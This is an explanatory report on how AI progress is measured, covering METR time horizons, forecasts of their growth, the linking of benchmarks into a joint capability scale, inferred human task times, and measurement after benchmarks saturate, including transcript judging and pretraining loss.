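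This evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, the lower end of the range is above one, and the TH2 figure also suggests a speed-up. A speed-up since 2024 is now much more likely than not, but its size is still uncertain by about a factor of two.

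### Cotra's forecast and a very wide interval

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows what these uncertainties mean in practice. Around her January median of 24 hours, she gave a 20% chance that the longest horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In March, Cotra worked out what different growth rates would have implied, starting from five hours:

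| Period used for the rate | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024, from METR's original study | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Her median was close to the first row because she had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. She had also counted from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out in late November. Including the missing month would raise the first figure to about 18 hours and the last to about 66. She concluded that she should have used the growth rate from the previous year instead of the previous seven years.

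The estimate for Opus 4.6 could hardly show whether a seven-month or a 3.5-month doubling time was right. Starting from the 5 hours 20 minutes that TH1.1 gave Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time predicts about seven hours for a model released two and a half months later, and a 3.5-month doubling time predicts about nine. Both predictions are below the estimate of 12 hours but inside its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval for the ratio between the two models' horizons would have been more useful to Cotra, because the models attempted the same tasks and some of the errors would cancel.

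She could still learn that 24 hours was probably too low. The next table takes the lower end of the interval, the estimate and the upper end, and adds ten months of growth at each rate:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | After ten months, doubling every 7 months | After ten months, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 14 hours | 38 hours |
| 12 hours | 32 hours | 87 hours |
| 66 hours | 178 hours | 478 hours |

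Only the shortest horizon combined with the slower rate gives a result below her January median. The other five results range from 32 to 478 hours, a factor of 15, so the interval was a good reason to raise the forecast but very little guide to how far. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, based partly on evidence from outside the suite, such as AI agents that had written a C compiler or converted a large game to run on another system, work that would take a person weeks or months.

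Cotra regards the wide interval as an advantage of the time horizon. The interval around a horizon widens when too few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model, whereas the interval around a percentage score narrows as the model approaches 100%, which can look like precision. She also doubted that her colleagues at METR could write tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. Two months later, METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours, so TH1.1 could no longer show whether even her original forecast had come true.

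She had another reason for leaving the upper end open, and better tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove it. A one-hour bug is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually work on different parts of a month-long project at the same time. Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs alone. The two are nearly the same for most of METR's tasks. If they differ on tasks that take weeks, a model might need only slightly more ability to go from an 80-hour project to an 800-hour one, and its time horizon would grow faster than exponentially even if the underlying progress were steady.

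## Can many benchmarks be joined into one scale that outlasts each of them?

METR's TH1.1 suite ran short of hard tasks in the spring of 2026, while some other benchmarks still had room for scores to rise. If researchers can put all these tests on one scale, they can keep measuring progress after any single test saturates. Schools try to link tests in this way to track children's progress from one year to the next.

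### How two tests come to share a scale

Suppose the Year 4 and Year 5 mathematics tests share ten questions. The school analyses each test separately with item response theory (IRT) and sets the average pupil's ability to 0 both times. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.8 on the Year 4 scale and −0.2 on the Year 5 scale. They are the same questions, so the two scales must be 1.0 apart. Adding 1.0 to every Year 5 figure puts both tests on the Year 4 scale, where the average Year 5 pupil is 1.0 ahead of the average Year 4 pupil.

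Psychologists call this linking. Shared test-takers work as well as shared questions. If the same group of pupils sits both tests and averages 1.4 on one scale and 0.4 on the other, the gap between the scales is again 1.0. Either way, the shared pupils or questions have to be informative on both tests. If every Year 5 pupil gets the ten shared questions right, those questions have no finite difficulty on the Year 5 scale and the link fails.

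Each link adds error. If the shifts have independent standard errors of 0.1, a chain of six links from Year 4 to Year 10 has a standard error of 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24. If every link overestimates the shift by 0.1, the total error is 0.6. Errors in the size of the unit compound, so if each link stretches the next scale by 5%, a unit in Year 10 is 34% too large, and pupils seem to learn faster as they get older. According to Lewis, schools' experience with such chains is discouraging, because the same children can appear to progress rapidly or to stall depending on the method, and there is little other evidence to show which result is right.

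### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used those models as the links. They treated each benchmark as one large test item and described its scores with a two-parameter IRT curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 4:

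| Capability of the model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 4% |
| 1.6 | 92% | 17% |
| 2.2 | 99.2% | 69% |
| 2.6 | 99.8% | 92% |

The software chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. The model at 1.6 provides the strongest link between the two benchmarks, because neither of its scores is very close to 0% or 100%. Between the last two models, the score rises by less than a point on the easy benchmark and by 23 points on the hard one. Moving the best model from 2.6 to 3.0 hardly changes its expected score on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark has almost no influence on the model's estimated capability. The easy benchmark still fixes the positions of the older models, and the hard benchmark extends the scale beyond them.

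The first version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores for about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer, and they didn't use release dates or computing power in the fit. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, called the index "saturation-proof".

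A joint scale can outlast its benchmarks only while some benchmark is still hard for the best models, and it is least reliable for the newest models. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. The first model to do well on one of them may then get too high a capability estimate, until other models also do well and the estimated difficulty falls.

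Too little overlap between sets of results can also make their scores impossible to compare. Anthropic runs its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, the internal and public results are so sparsely connected that Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

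### How fast is the index rising?

On the original scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best-fitting single break in the trend came in April 2024, when growth nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

Ho and colleagues tested this way of finding breaks on simulated data. When growth doubled, the method usually detected it within two to three months. But when growth was steady, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag a possible speed-up for further study. The 2024 break fell just short of the twofold change they required for an alarm.

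The published index has different units. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. At launch, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The rate for models without this ability was six points a year. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double about every 130 days at the faster rate and every ten months at the slower one.

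The first figure is almost exactly METR's 131 days for models since 2023. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with one built from other benchmarks. Between March 2024 and October 2026, the best models improved by 1.16 standard deviations a year on Epoch AI's index and 1.24 on the other.

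Growth may have sped up again in the autumn of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind the two leaders. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score of 162 in June would have given about 168 by then.

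Six points isn't much compared with the uncertainty at the top of the scale. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress, while the interval for o3 was half as wide. This is partly because GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, so uncertainty grows with distance from that score.

Perfect scores also cause problems for a combined scale. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) described a new way of calculating the index that gives better-founded uncertainty estimates. Two weeks later, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out that the results depend on how the calculation clips scores of 100%, meaning how it replaces them with slightly lower ones.

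On a logistic curve, a score of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and a score of 99.9% to 6.9. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, that difference equals 0.58 units of capability, or about a year of progress at the original rate. Other benchmarks would dilute the effect on a model's overall score, but fewer of them can do so once several are close to their maximum scores.

### Predicting a time horizon from other benchmarks

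An index that covers many tests can also predict the result of a test that a model hasn't taken. Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's horizons and obtained this formula:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85), while the median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the fit gives a horizon of about three hours, which is between METR's two measurements of 138 and 214 minutes. Ho and colleagues translate capability growth of 0.55 units a year into a horizon doubling time of around five months, although their formula gives 4.1 months.

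In February 2026, a forecaster used this approach to predict the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR had published either. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and refitted it on ten benchmarks of reasoning and independent work. The forecaster then related the resulting capability estimates to the horizons that METR had measured for eight models in 2025.

The two new models shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, among the three scores the forecaster had for GPT-5.3 Codex and the four for Opus 4.6. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 63%, but the prediction for Opus was far higher, mainly because Opus had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the fit. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex instead.

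Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results, including an outstanding one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although no result for either had changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took a clear lead at 11 hours. Ho and colleagues described this problem with new benchmarks, and it affects the models that forecasters most want to compare.

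METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to judge how accurate the predictions were. The forecaster predicted 8.7 hours, which is well below METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours but close to the roughly eight hours that a shared slope gives.

An index can estimate a model's capability better when it has more scores. Epoch AI later put Opus 4.5 at 150.0 points and Opus 4.6 at 155.0. Under the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, Opus 4.6's horizon should be 10 hours 40 minutes, twice Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. The index's 90% interval for Opus 4.6 spans the equivalent of about two thirds of a doubling, while METR's 95% interval spans more than three and a half doublings.

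The index is more precise because many benchmarks contribute to it. But converting it into hours adds error, and the conversion is based on models whose horizons METR could measure. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above Opus 4.5, which at five points per doubling would give it a horizon of about 150 hours. The longest task in TH1.1 takes 30 hours, so that suite can't be used to test whether five points still correspond to a doubling at such lengths.

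### Inferring human times from models' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the opposite direction and estimated how long tasks take people from which models pass them. They collected results on METR's 170 original tasks and on four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified, with faults in real software
- Cybench, with problems from cybersecurity contests
- MLE-bench, with machine-learning competitions
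- GDPval, with professional work from 44 occupations

Liu and colleagues used a two-parameter IRT model to place the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model on one scale. They then fitted a straight line relating the difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of their human times. The line had an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. They used this line to estimate the human time for tasks that nobody has timed.

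The same line converts a model's ability into a horizon, since a model should pass half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. Liu and colleagues took the best model from each two-month period and found that the horizon doubled about every six months, which they regard as independent support for METR's result.

The combined scale is less independent of METR than it seems, because all the human times come from METR, and few models link the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues list six models with results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. One of those six also had results on Cybench, and none had any on MLE-bench or GDPval. The METR results end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so every later model was placed on METR's scale mainly through SWE-bench Verified, where the best models were already near the ceiling.

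A ceiling in the middle of the chain would make recent growth look too slow, and there are signs of this. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro and estimated a horizon of about two hours for their best model. They had only SWE-bench Verified results for Opus 4.5. METR estimated a horizon of almost five hours for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, although its wide interval just includes two hours.

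Liu and colleagues checked the inferred times in two ways. On SWE-bench Verified, the times increased across the annotators' four categories, which run from under 15 minutes to over four hours. This evidence is weaker for short tasks, because METR found that the annotators had badly underestimated how long the easiest repairs take. On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the time in which people had first solved the problem in a contest, but the R² was only 0.45. A scale based on METR's times should also give longer times than the contest records, because those records come from fast solvers and METR's times come from typical successful professionals.

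### Can inferred times replace measured ones for long tasks?

Inferred times would be most useful for long tasks, which are expensive to time, but the method has the least data on those tasks. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench problems that no model had solved, because IRT can't reliably estimate their difficulty. A suite meant to last several years needs many tasks that no model has solved yet.

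Once some models pass a long task, the method gives an estimate of its human time, but that estimate depends on extending the line. METR measured human times for only six of the original tasks of eight hours or more. If tasks of 30 hours and 300 hours were equally hard for models, the method would give them the same human time, and nobody would discover the mistake without timing people.

A more basic problem is that if researchers calculate human time from difficulty, a model's time horizon adds no information beyond its ability. The formula then always converts steady growth in ability into exponential growth in hours. METR's own exponential trend, by contrast, is an empirical finding, because people timed the tasks, or at least the shorter ones.

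Inferred times could still help find errors. If an expert estimates that a task takes 16 hours but models complete it as often as two-hour tasks, METR could use its limited budget to time that task first. Only a timed attempt can show whether the task really takes people two hours or is long work that happens to suit AI.

### How difficulty rises with human time

Nguyen and Fithian directly tested BRIDGE's assumption of a straight line. They used results from 26 models on TH1.1's 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families of related tasks. Their first statistical model is the shared spline that beat METR's straight line in cross-validation. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls.

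Their second is a Rasch-type IRT model, which gives every task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is again the shared spline. The family effect allows a whole group of related tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for one task. How much tasks differ in difficulty can also vary with length. The model gives repeated runs on one task less weight, because they usually agree. To get a horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success rate over all the difficulties a new task of a given length might have, then find the length at which this average is 50%.

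For the cross-validation, they divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They measured the errors in four ways. Two were standard measures of how well predicted probabilities match passes and failures. With the other two, they assessed the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and passes on longer ones. They calculated each of the four with three weightings for large families, for 12 measures in all.

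Like the spline, their second model beat the shared-slope logistic curve on every measure. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance for most AI models, so the evidence comes from pooling all 26. For the six AI models with the largest improvements, some of the new time-horizon estimates fell outside METR's published intervals.

All six had METR horizons in or near the range from two to 30 minutes of human time, where the curve is nearly flat. Two models with horizons of four and 15 minutes have similar success rates on tasks of every length, although the second horizon is almost four times the first. Elsewhere on the scale, the same ratio means a much larger gain in success rates. The flat stretch also makes human times hard to infer, because models' results don't show whether a task in this range takes people three minutes or 25. Most of the human times that Liu and colleagues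 inferred for SWE-bench Verified were between one minute and an hour.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability estimates from their second model in place of its horizons. After a simple change of units, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the model's own horizons did. METR's straight line converts ability into minutes at a constant rate, even where difficulty is flat, so METR's chart is roughly a chart of ability with its axis labeled in minutes.

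This weakens one explanation for the speed-up in 2024, when the best horizons passed through the flat range. If METR's chart had shown true horizons, it would have risen quickly in that range even with little gain in ability. But the chart tracks ability so closely that the flat range probably explains only a small part of the speed-up.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve may become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those now in the suite. METR's usual fit won't show it if that happens. A plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time would show it, but only after METR has added tasks of that length and models have begun to pass some of them.

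### Does any scale have equal units?

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis rejects this. The size of a unit depends on the logistic curve Epoch AI chose to convert scores into capability, and another curve would give different units.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Lewis notes that it fitted the scores just as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. The two differ most near the ceiling. A rise from 95% to 99% is more than twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 90% to 95% on the logistic curve, but slightly smaller on the straight line. The benchmark scores don't show which is right. Lewis expects the choice to change the gaps between particular models more than the broad trend.

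Time horizons have real units, but Lewis argues that equal increases in hours aren't equal gains in capability either. METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. If every minute counted equally, the 426 minutes gained in one release would be a greater advance than all earlier AI research. Lewis suspects that hours exaggerate differences between people too, because the time someone needs for a task rises exponentially as it gets harder for them. A child might take weeks over a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as capable.

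Education researchers debated this question before AI researchers did. In 2009 the economist Dale Ballou pointed out that the usual methods for judging teachers treat a ten-point gain as the same amount of learning for a weak pupil and a strong one. Item response theory (IRT) is supposed to produce scales on which this is true, but Ballou argued that it is hard to confirm that a test meets the necessary conditions. He proposed methods that use only the order of pupils' scores, and found that they could change the estimates of teachers' effectiveness.

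The best defense of time horizons is that they are meaningful even without equal units of ability. A ten-hour horizon means that a model should pass half of the suite's tasks that take people ten hours, which anyone can check by timing people and running the model. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring and trace the idea to the Lexile Framework, which similarly ties readers' ability to an outside measure. An index score of 155 has no such meaning until someone translates it into results on a particular test.

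Anchoring a scale to human time works only if human time predicts which tasks models find hard. Nguyen and Fithian report that it does so well for METR's software tasks but poorly for questions about videos and for a broad range of office work. The measured time also depends on who is being timed, as the gap between METR's contractors and its own maintainers showed. The reply therefore justifies saying that horizons double every four months on tasks like METR's, but not that AI becomes twice as capable every four months.

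### Which claims about acceleration survive a change of scale?

Changing the scale can make gradual acceleration disappear. If a score rises steadily faster for ten years, stretching the lower part of the scale and compressing the upper part can always turn the graph into a straight line. This doesn't change the order of the models or the dates on which they pass any given level.

Epoch AI's comparison between 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for models without reasoning is open to this objection. The best reasoning models went from 137 to 162 points, and the best models without reasoning from 126 to 138, so the two rates were measured on almost entirely different parts of the scale. If each point below 137 represented a bit more than twice as much progress as each point above it, the two groups would have improved equally fast.

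A sudden change in growth is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. If growth on the index really doubled within a few weeks in April 2024, it also doubled at that moment on every scale that is a smooth function of the index, because a smooth conversion multiplies the growth rates just before and just after the break by the same factor. However, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, which produces a sharp break even if the change took a year.

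The index may also have begun to measure something slightly different in 2024, just as the new models appeared. Lewis found that benchmarks released from then on had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many tested the mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning at which those models excelled. Lewis admits that the same pattern would arise if progress had sped up and the index had measured it correctly.

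Lewis proposes a similar seam in time horizons, between METR's shortest questions and its longer software tasks. This explains 2024 less convincingly, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, far beyond the 30-second limit of the short questions. If the seam distorted growth, most of the effect should have come before 2024.

Claims about delays avoid the problem altogether, because a delay is the same length whatever the units of capability. Mantell and Stewart, for example, report that the best models with downloadable weights score about the same in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The timing of a forecast doesn't depend on the units either. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score for 2030, and models came within three points of it more than three years early. Epoch AI's repair of the test explains some of that, but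 a change of units can't explain any of it.

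## What makes progress measurable again after a test saturates?

Once the best models pass every task in every benchmark on a joint scale, researchers can write harder tasks, look more closely at how models solved the easy ones, or measure something other than passes and failures. Each approach supplies information that the saturated test lacked but requires a new assumption.

### Longer tasks

Adding harder tasks that a model sometimes fails makes it possible to estimate both its horizon and the slope of its curve, neither of which can be estimated well from a saturated suite. In an earlier example, a model passed nine out of ten 16-hour tasks, and its estimated horizon was 73, 203 or 720 hours depending on the slope assumed. Suppose METR adds ten tasks that take people 128 hours each. The model should pass about three of them if the slope is 1.0, six if it is 0.6 and seven if it is 0.4.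 If it passes five, its horizon is about 128 hours whatever the slope, and the results from both groups of tasks give a slope of about 0.73.

TH2, the suite METR released in November 2026, extends the range by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) over TH1.1 and TH2 together, compared with the 131 days METR had found on TH1.1 for models since 2023.

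The new assumption is about how long the tasks take people. Timing people on all ten 128-hour tasks, with four attempts at each, would take more than 5,000 hours, twice as many as METR collected for its original study. METR would probably have to rely on experts' estimates for most of these tasks, as it did for the long tasks in TH1.1.

Fitting a trend across two suites also assumes that task lengths are comparable between them. Suppose the measured horizon rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 68 hours by November, doubling every 3.6 months. If experts had overestimated the length of the new tasks by a factor of two, the real horizon would be 34 hours and the doubling time six months. If they had underestimated it by the same factor, the doubling time would be 2.6 months.

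The mix of tasks could cause the opposite error. If models do worse on open-ended work than on tidy problems of the same length, a suite with more open-ended tasks will give the newest models shorter horizons, and growth will look too slow. After the move to TH1.1 changed the trend, METR wrote that it needed to define which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure.

Running the same models on both suites would show whether horizons jump between them. This comparison works only for models that both suites can measure, so it can't reveal an error confined to the longest tasks. The plot of difficulty against human time that Nguyen and Fithian recommend could reveal some errors of that kind. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of diagnostics for their horizons and calculate a separate measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

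Longer tasks postpone saturation only briefly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, making the longest tasks eight times as long gains 11 months. To gain two years, METR would have to make them about 100 times as long. The 30-hour tasks in TH1.1 would become 3,000-hour tasks, each requiring a year and a half of one person's work.

Testing each model also takes time, usually at least one or two weeks at METR. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repairs. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were still missing.

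METR must also check that a model had a large enough budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This matters more as tasks get longer. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a project fails because of a limit METR chose. If a suite had many such failures, it would seem unsaturated even though the budget was what kept scores low.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's first suite left out work that only people can judge, but the November update includes some. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

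Like a test that every model passes, a test that every model fails can't give a growth rate. It sets an upper limit on ability but no lower one. A finer scale helps somewhat. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design might reach the bar without being useful to METR, however. The ratings show improvement, but two verbal grades a year apart can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

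The weak results raise doubt about the 3.6-month trend, because tasks that are easy for METR to score are also easy for companies to train on. Reinforcement learning requires a way to reward good attempts. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, millions of times if necessary, but no existing program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing, and people may need months to find out. A suite of automatically scored tasks therefore over-represents the work at which training improves models most.

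OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. However, METR's tasks were both easier and more verifiable, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the gap. Better evidence comes from METR's follow-up research, in which models' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Code can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard to maintain.

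In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees.

These results show that a horizon from automatically scored tasks overstates what models can do in other work. They provide much less evidence about how fast the horizon grows in that work. Suppose the horizon on judgement tasks is a tenth of the horizon on scored tasks. If both double every 3.6 months, the horizon on judgement tasks is always 12 months behind, and the published doubling time is right for both. If the horizon on judgement tasks takes twice as long to double, the gap grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 32 in a year.

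Some evidence suggests that the delay is constant. On TH1's shorter tasks, success rates rose equally fast in the messier and cleaner halves, and evaluation design improved noticeably within a year. But a program scored both halves. Until METR has several years of ratings on judgement tasks, a forecaster who uses the 3.6 months to predict when AI will automate research has to assume that the delay stays constant.

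### What a correct answer still reveals

Two pupils may both get full marks in arithmetic, though one solved the last sum in three clean lines and the other filled a page and crossed most of it out. A teacher can see this difference by reading their working, but not by looking at their marks.

AI evaluations record how a model worked on each task in a transcript of its reasoning, messages and use of software tools. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an attempt to estimate ability from these transcripts when scores no longer help. The researchers simulated saturation with existing results so they could check their estimates.

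The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. For each group, they called a test item saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. The methods under test could see only saturated items, and only transcripts in which the new model had succeeded, so its score carried no information. The researchers withheld the harder items and used them to calculate each model's true ability with IRT.

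The main test covered 16 new models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The researchers compared four methods:

- Transcript features: simple properties such as length and writing style.
- Transcript embeddings: a list of numbers that represents the text as a whole.
- Absolute scoring: a language model gives each transcript a mark.
- Pairwise judging: a language model compares two transcripts for signs of greater ability.

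Each method converted its results into ability using seven or eight models from the previous half-year, whose abilities were known. As a baseline, the researchers assumed every new model had the average ability of those older models. The table shows the average squared error, in squared units of the ability scale.

| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judging | Transcript features | Transcript embeddings | Absolute scoring |
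|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All subjects | 1.37 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Pairwise judging had a squared error 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's. It typically missed by half a unit of ability, while the baseline missed by 1.2 units. It was the only method significantly better than the baseline overall, but when the researchers looked at each subject separately, the difference was clear only in coding and cybersecurity.

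The factor of 5.3 overstates the method's accuracy, because the baseline assumes that AI made no progress in half a year. If new models are on average one unit better than old ones, that assumption alone adds 1.0 to the baseline's squared error. Adding the usual half-year's gain to the baseline could remove much of this error without using any transcripts. A fairer test would compare the judge with a forecast based on release dates. Still, the other three methods had to predict the same upward shift and did far worse, so the judge must be using information in the transcripts that they miss.

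That information is spread across each transcript. In mathematics and coding, removing the first, middle or last third of every transcript did not significantly increase the error. Removing the model's reasoning increased it more, from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding.

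This is a practical problem because many companies hide their models' reasoning. The researchers therefore tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks with all reasoning removed. The judge beat the baseline on all six. But the baseline is weakest in coding, and the science result suggests that hidden reasoning would be more of an obstacle in science.

The judge's errors also didn't grow as new models moved further above the best older model, but the other methods' errors did. This is encouraging for work near a ceiling, where researchers need to estimate how far the newest model has moved beyond the range the test can measure.

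### When a new kind of model arrives

Pairwise judging failed badly on the first reasoning models, which were among the early 2025 models. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge placed all five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Deleting the reasoning from their transcripts reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text can explain only part of the failure.

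The method has to use older models to estimate how much more ability a better-looking solution indicates. Suppose that among older models, winning ten percentage points more of the comparisons goes with half a unit more ability. A new training technique then produces a model that solves easy problems only slightly more elegantly but can solve hard ones that no earlier model could. The judge picks its easy solutions ten points more often, so the method rates it half a unit better. It is actually three units better, but its transcripts on easy problems look the same as those of a modestly improved model.

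A growth rate calculated from such estimates would be wrong just when progress sped up. If ability had been rising by one unit every half-year and then rose by 3.5 in the next, but a judge placed the new models 2.5 units too low, the estimated gain would still be one unit. Censored regression has the same weakness with school tests, because it also relies on a relationship that held earlier to estimate what the test can't measure.

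Researchers can recalibrate the judge once they know the abilities of some models of the new kind. But they can measure those abilities only with items that the new models sometimes fail, and someone has to write those items first. Researchers can therefore use transcripts to measure progress between one hard test and the next, as long as models change gradually in the meantime.

Even then, the method isn't reliable in every subject. It failed to beat the baseline in four of ten earlier and later test periods in mathematics and science. One of the four was mathematics in early 2026, a year after reasoning models had arrived.

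### A measure without passes and failures

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage only:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

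If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50% every time, the loss is 0.69, and at 60% it falls to 0.51. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Loss can show differences between models that pass/fail scoring misses. Suppose one model gives the right token a 98% probability and another gives it 99%. Both pass a test that checks only the top guess, but their losses on that token are 0.020 and 0.010. A long text contains many thousands of tokens on which to measure such differences.

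In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's aim of a common metric for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards.

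*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

Loss also has a limit, but nobody can read it off the scale. The limit is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible names a programmer gave a variable. How much progress a fall in loss represents depends on where that limit is. If the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the model has removed half of its avoidable loss if the limit is 0.40, but a fifth if the limit is 0.10.

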